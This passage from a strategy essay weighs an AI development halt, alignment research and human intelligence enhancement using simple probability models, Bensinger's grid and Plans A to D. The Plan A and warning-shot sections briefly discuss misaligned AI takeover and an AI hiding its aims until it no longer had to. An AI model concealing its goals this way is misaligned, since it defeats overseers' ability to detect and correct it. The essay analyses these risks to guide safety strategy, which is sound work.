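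Whether the extra decades are worth it depends on how likely someone thinks ordinary researchers are to solve alignment. Suppose a halt has a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year. A 30-year halt that relies on ordinary researchers then has a 55 percent chance of lasting, and a 55-year halt that relies on enhanced ones has a 33 percent chance. A pessimist who gives ordinary researchers a 1 percent chance of solving alignment and enhanced ones 30 percent gets overall chances of about 0.5 and 10 percent, so enhancement looks essential. Someone who puts those chances at 50 and 80 percent gets 27 and 26 percent, and has no reason to wait. A sensible government would let ordinary researchers keep trying while the enhanced children grew up, so it would not have to choose at the start.

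Yudkowsky and Soares say that people who dislike enhancement can still help them shut down frontier AI and argue about the rest later. This is a sensible way to build a coalition, since a treaty that required genetic engineering would lose many supporters. But a government that ruled out enhancement and accepted the pessimists' view of present researchers would need another reason to expect that the halt could ever safely end.

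## How the routes depend on one another

The value of each kind of work depends partly on how well the others are going. Enhanced researchers could help only if a halt lasted until they grew up, and a halt would prevent disaster only if somebody used the time to make superintelligence safe.

### A halt and a use for it

Let H be the probability that governments bring about a halt. Let R be the probability that, if they do, people use the time well enough to survive. Then:

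Survival through a halt = H × R

If we invent values of 5 percent for H and 40 percent for R, this comes to 2 percent. Raising H by one percentage point then adds 0.4 percentage points to the chance of survival, eight times as much as the 0.05 added by raising R by one point.

The order reverses if a treaty is likely. With H at 80 percent and R at 10 percent, raising H by one percentage point adds 0.1 points to the chance of survival, while raising R by one point adds 0.8. A successful campaign therefore makes research more valuable.

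The order can also reverse for someone who expects little from the halt itself. The pessimist at the end of the last section thought a halt had about a 0.5 percent chance of ending well if it relied on ordinary researchers, and about 10 percent if it relied on enhanced ones. A point of H therefore adds 0.1 points of survival if enhancement is part of the plan, but only 0.005 without it. The smaller figure is a tenth of what a point of R would add with H at 5 percent. Someone who shares this view of present researchers and also rejects enhancement has little reason to campaign for a halt, apart from the extra years of life it would give people.

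The formula doesn't account for how much work each point takes. If raising H by a point takes ten times as much work as raising R by a point, research is the better choice even in the first example. Proportional gains are easier to compare, because raising either factor by a tenth raises the product by a tenth. Some work raises both factors. Better ways to monitor chips could make a treaty easier to sign and harder to cheat on. If they raised H from 5 to 5.5 percent and R from 40 to 44 percent, the chance of survival would rise from 2 to 2.42 percent.

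It also leaves out survival without a halt. If N is the probability of surviving when no halt happens, then:

Survival = H × R + (1 − H) × N

Raising the chance of a halt (H) by one percentage point raises the overall chance of survival by R − N points, where R is the chance of survival with a halt and N is the chance without one. If R is 40 percent, the gain is 0.39 points for someone who puts N at 1 percent, but only 0.1 for someone who puts it at 30 percent. If N is higher than R, a halt does harm. Raising N by one point adds 1 − H points, or 0.95 when H is 5 percent, so alignment work that succeeds without a halt would be the most valuable work if people could make progress on it. Researchers with almost no hope don't pursue it because they think it is almost impossible to raise N by even one point.

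### Bensinger's grid

When the agent foundations team left MIRI in 2024, some readers asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would stop supporting research that could use one. Rob Bensinger answered with a grid that sorts projects by whether they are alignment work and whether they are valuable without a pause or with one. He left the cells empty, so the examples below come from the routes in earlier sections.

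| | Alignment work | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable without a pause | Training and monitoring methods for current models | Protecting models from theft |
| Valuable given a pause | Agent foundations | Research on raising human intelligence |

The top row of the grid raises N in the formula, and the bottom row raises R. Campaigning for a halt raises H, so it doesn't fit naturally in the grid. Bensinger said that MIRI focused mainly on making a halt more likely and improving the world's general understanding of the situation, but was open to promising projects of all four kinds. MIRI's leaders had too little hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, though Bensinger thought it was good that the work existed.

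One critic objected that delaying superintelligence by a year achieves little if nobody does useful alignment research in that year, and wanted the field to maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of progress. By that measure, a five-year delay with 60 researchers (300 researcher-years) beats a ten-year delay with 20 (200 researcher-years). Another reader pointed out that even if the plan is for enhanced people to solve alignment, they will want as much earlier work as possible to build on.

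This objection is more serious if the halt is short. If training a theorist takes three years, only existing theorists can contribute during a two-year pause, so somebody has to support them beforehand. A 30-year halt leaves time to train thousands, including some former capability researchers who need new jobs. MIRI wants a long halt, so it can neglect research now with less damage than a group that expects to win only a short pause. But MIRI may get only a short pause, in which case the critic would be right.

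Peter Barnett of MIRI's governance team argues that people should stop AI progress as soon as possible and then work out what to do next. For now, he writes, they only need to reach "a state where we aren't in imminent danger" and don't need a full plan. This is sensible if the danger is as close as he thinks. A legislator who is less sure of that will probably ask what the pause is for, and a good answer could raise H as well as R.

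A halt also needs some cooperation from the people it would put out of work. The same critic of MIRI expected that after an American shutdown, countries such as the United Arab Emirates would try to recruit American AI researchers. Researchers who thought MIRI's arguments were foolish would be more likely to accept. A treaty would be easier to enforce if the few thousand people able to break it believed in it, though MIRI has good reason to prioritize officials, who can make laws.

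### Plans for different levels of political will

In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation with his colleague Buck Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 35 percent. He put the chance of any catastrophic outcome, including a power grab by people, at about 50 percent. He labels plans by letter according to how much governments and companies are willing to do.

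| Plan | Who is willing to act | How it might end well |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China agree to a verified slowdown | Closely guarded AIs help solve alignment over about a decade |
| B | The US government would go as far as sabotaging foreign projects | A military advantage buys more time |
| C | A responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead and will spend that lead on safety | The company hands its safety work to AIs it has reason to trust |
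| D | A safety team can't stop its own company | The team finishes the most basic safety work in time |

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote a detailed roadmap for Plan C, which *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises. In the plan, a leading AI company keeps improving its models until they could, at least in principle, take over safety research. It then stops and spends most of its lead checking and improving their alignment. Finally, it lets the models manage the development of their successors, and keeps part of its lead so that the models don't have to rush. Greenblatt and Larsen say that a misaligned takeover is arguably the most likely result even if the company follows this plan, and they expect real companies to behave much less reasonably.

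They also considered what a company should do if alignment looks too hard. It could stop, put everything into safety research and let its rivals overtake it, though they doubt a chief executive would allow this. It could also use AI to develop brain emulation. They guess that this would take three to five years with powerful AIs and an enormous budget, and call it almost hopeless under Plan C. So a company acting alone would probably have to rely on the AIs, and near-hopeless researchers think nobody can do that safely.

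In July 2026, Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a full scenario for Plan A. Larsen said the aim was to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In the scenario, the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect, then jointly raise the limit on how capable AI may be. In the mid-2030s they pause when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts. These AIs work on alignment inside guarded data centres, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 rather than 2030.

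Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that the scenario's authors give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if it does. If everything short of total catastrophe counts as survival, R is 85 percent and H × R is between about 4 and 17 percent. Raising H by one percentage point would then increase H × R at least four times as much as raising R by one point. Because Kokotajlo is hopeful about R, he has more reason to seek an agreement than someone who expects the time to be wasted. He is still pessimistic overall, because he doesn't expect people to solve these problems in time.

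Kokotajlo and MIRI disagree mainly about who would do the research. He thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough for humans alone, but a few years might be if the researchers included huge numbers of honest, human-level AIs thinking a hundred times faster than people. A researcher with almost no hope would object that an AI able to do the hardest parts of alignment may already be too dangerous to trust. If so, R under Plan A could be closer to 5 percent than to 85.

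Supporters of Plan A reply that longer stops have their own dangers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) notes that the treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, and the last one expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. AI Futures Project assumes that China might hide 1.5 percent of its chips, and calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to become decisive. Cheaper training would eventually let anyone hide a dangerous project. An agreement with a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year has a 60 percent chance of lasting the ten years Plan A needs, but only a 6 percent chance of lasting the 55 years in the embryo-editing example.

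A failed agreement could also leave the world worse off than no agreement. Kokotajlo warns that if chips pile up during a slowdown, companies that start racing again could have ten or even a hundred times as much compute, so the race would go faster than before. Plan A would therefore have governments destroy the newer data centres if the deal broke down. That sounds very difficult to do during a crisis between rivals.

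The scenario also includes Plan S, a much longer stop. Kokotajlo calls it a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A. In the discussion under the scenario, one reader argued that human enhancement is the obvious use for the extra decades. Kokotajlo considered enhancement only one of several ways the world might become better prepared, and worried that enhanced people might build superintelligence faster.

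The two camps need much of the same work. Supporters of a shutdown argue that Plan A already requires registered chips, inspectors and an agreement between rivals, and that a full stop would take only a few more steps. This seems right, so someone developing inspection tools doesn't have to decide how long the halt should last, but someone telling politicians what the time is for does.

### If alignment seems to improve

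Real progress on alignment would raise N and R, but even the appearance of progress could lower H, because a politician who thinks companies are solving the problem has less reason to stop them. The commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy who worried about its credibility also feared that a loss of credibility would hurt everyone else calling for a pause, including people who want one for different reasons.

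The commenter was one of those people. They estimated a 50 percent chance of disaster from alignment failure and, if alignment succeeded, a 50 percent chance of disaster anyway, for instance because people misused the result, for a total of 75 percent. Disaster here included losing most of the future's potential value. If good news cut the risk of alignment failure to 10 percent, the total would still be 55 percent, so the commenter could welcome the news and keep asking for a pause. A campaigner who had said only that nobody could solve alignment would have to deny the news or change position.

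The commenter suggested adding other arguments, such as that humans aren't yet wise enough for godlike power. A member of MIRI's staff thought this was dangerous, because if governments believe bad people could use a superintelligence for their own ends, they will also believe good people could, and will try to build it first. Vice President Vance's worry about China suggests this fear is realistic.

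MIRI's reply also contained a safer way to present its argument, using three claims that officials can check for themselves: alignment is unsolved, experts don't agree on how to solve it, and many leaders in the field see a serious chance of failing to solve it in time. Officials can't easily check whether a solution is generations away. Campaigners who rely on those three claims have less to retract if models improve, though the three alone may not persuade anyone to support a halt of several decades.

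Warnings can also damage research. One reader complained that MIRI, by giving up on alignment, had demoralised many young people who might have worked on it. Another also found the decision demoralising, but said that people should do what they think works and not pretend in order to motivate others. That principle is better, but following it does harm if the people who leave are the ones needed for a halt.

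### If a halt needs a disaster first

MIRI's critic thought MIRI would achieve a halt only after a warning shot, and that earlier advocacy might make no difference by then, because the disaster would have convinced everyone.

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a warning shot before superintelligence, and a 1 percent chance of a halt if none comes. Suppose also that a warning shot leads to a halt 10 percent of the time if nobody has prepared, and 15 percent of the time if campaigners have already explained the danger and written a treaty. Preparation then raises H, the overall chance of a halt, from 3.7 to 5.2 percent, even though it doesn't change the chance of a halt without a warning shot. Advocacy is redundant only if governments would make the same choice without it.

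Astral Codex Ten cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what follows. After an AI disaster, a frightened government could ban superintelligence, but it could also just fix one security flaw, or take over the leading company and race China. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a small test of this. The British bill that ControlAI drafted reached the House of Commons about eight weeks later, and Sanders introduced his own bill in the Senate about two weeks after that. So far the incident has helped produce bills and talks but not a halt, which suggests that having a plan ready helps, but that something much worse might have to happen before a government adopts it.

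Relying on a warning shot is still a bad strategy for a pessimist. Kokotajlo says that an intelligent AI with the wrong aims might hide them until it no longer had to, so the most dangerous systems could give no warning. A late warning would leave little time to act, because AI may already be doing most AI research by then, and inspectors would find a halt much harder to verify. In the example above, 70 percent of futures contain no warning shot, and doubling the chance of a halt in those futures from 1 to 2 percent would raise H by 0.7 percentage points. That is about half of what preparing for a disaster adds, so trying to bring about a halt without a warning shot is worth some effort.

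### Personal fit

How good someone is at a kind of work can matter more than how valuable that work is when an average person does it. Suppose halt work is worth twice as much as theory when an average person does each, but a particular mathematician would be three times better than average at theory and only average at halt work. Theory is then the better choice for them by 3 to 2. But if they are certain that no theory will be ready in time, halt work is the better choice, because ability multiplies the value of a route and theory would be worth nothing.

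Technical people can support a halt through technical work. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's view that people who understand hardware should build devices to verify an agreement, kits that limit existing chips to running models rather than training them, and auditing tools that protect companies' secrets. He wants people in policy to work on smaller measures such as chip tracking, whistleblower protection and limits on compute for research. One idea is to require companies to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers.

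MIRI's governance team runs a fellowship that lets people test this kind of fit. The 2026 programme lasts eight weeks, pays $1,200 a week and takes between 5 and 20 people, mostly working remotely. MIRI looks for people who have experience in research or policy and can work alone for long periods on questions that are partly technical and partly political. It also uses the programme to find permanent staff. Someone unsure about changing fields risks much less by trying the work for eight weeks than by resigning and moving to Washington.

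Some technical researchers have moved into public work successfully. Soares, for example, helped write the 2015 paper on corrigibility and later co-wrote a bestseller. But such cases are a biased sample, because people rarely write about researchers who tried policy work, failed to persuade anyone and returned to technical research. Public work also requires different skills. One person with experience of policy discussions expected officials to ask very different questions from those that technical readers ask online. A researcher who argues well on a forum may be poor at explaining the same point to a senator's adviser in ten minutes.

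A good test is to write a briefing, show it to someone in government, and see whether they ask for another. A person whose briefings go unread can still raise R by doing research, or pay someone else to campaign.

### What each route assumes

| Route | Premises it needs | What it needs from other work |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work in a frontier lab | Alignment is tractable, the company uses the results, and the work does more good than it does harm by speeding up AI | Enough political will for the company to spend time on safety |
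| Independent research and evaluation | Researchers can get enough access, and somebody acts on what they find | Laws or public pressure that make companies respond |
| Technical governance | Dangerous AI still needs resources that inspectors can find | Campaigns that make governments want to use the tools |
| International halt | The United States and China come to fear superintelligence more than they fear losing the race, and neither can cheat successfully | Verification tools, public support and a good use for the time |
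| Campaigns and laws for a pause or ban | Public worry turns into votes, and a pause gains useful time or leads to a longer halt | Clear explanations of the danger and a treaty for national laws to build towards |
| Public communication | People who understand the danger act on it, and the message stays credible as models improve | Bills and treaties that are ready to adopt |
| Agent foundations | A useful theory exists, somebody can find it, and engineers can apply it to real systems | Probably a halt of a decade or more, and AI developers who will use the result |
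| Raising human intelligence | The methods work, and enough enhanced people choose to make AI safe | A halt of roughly 30 to 55 years |
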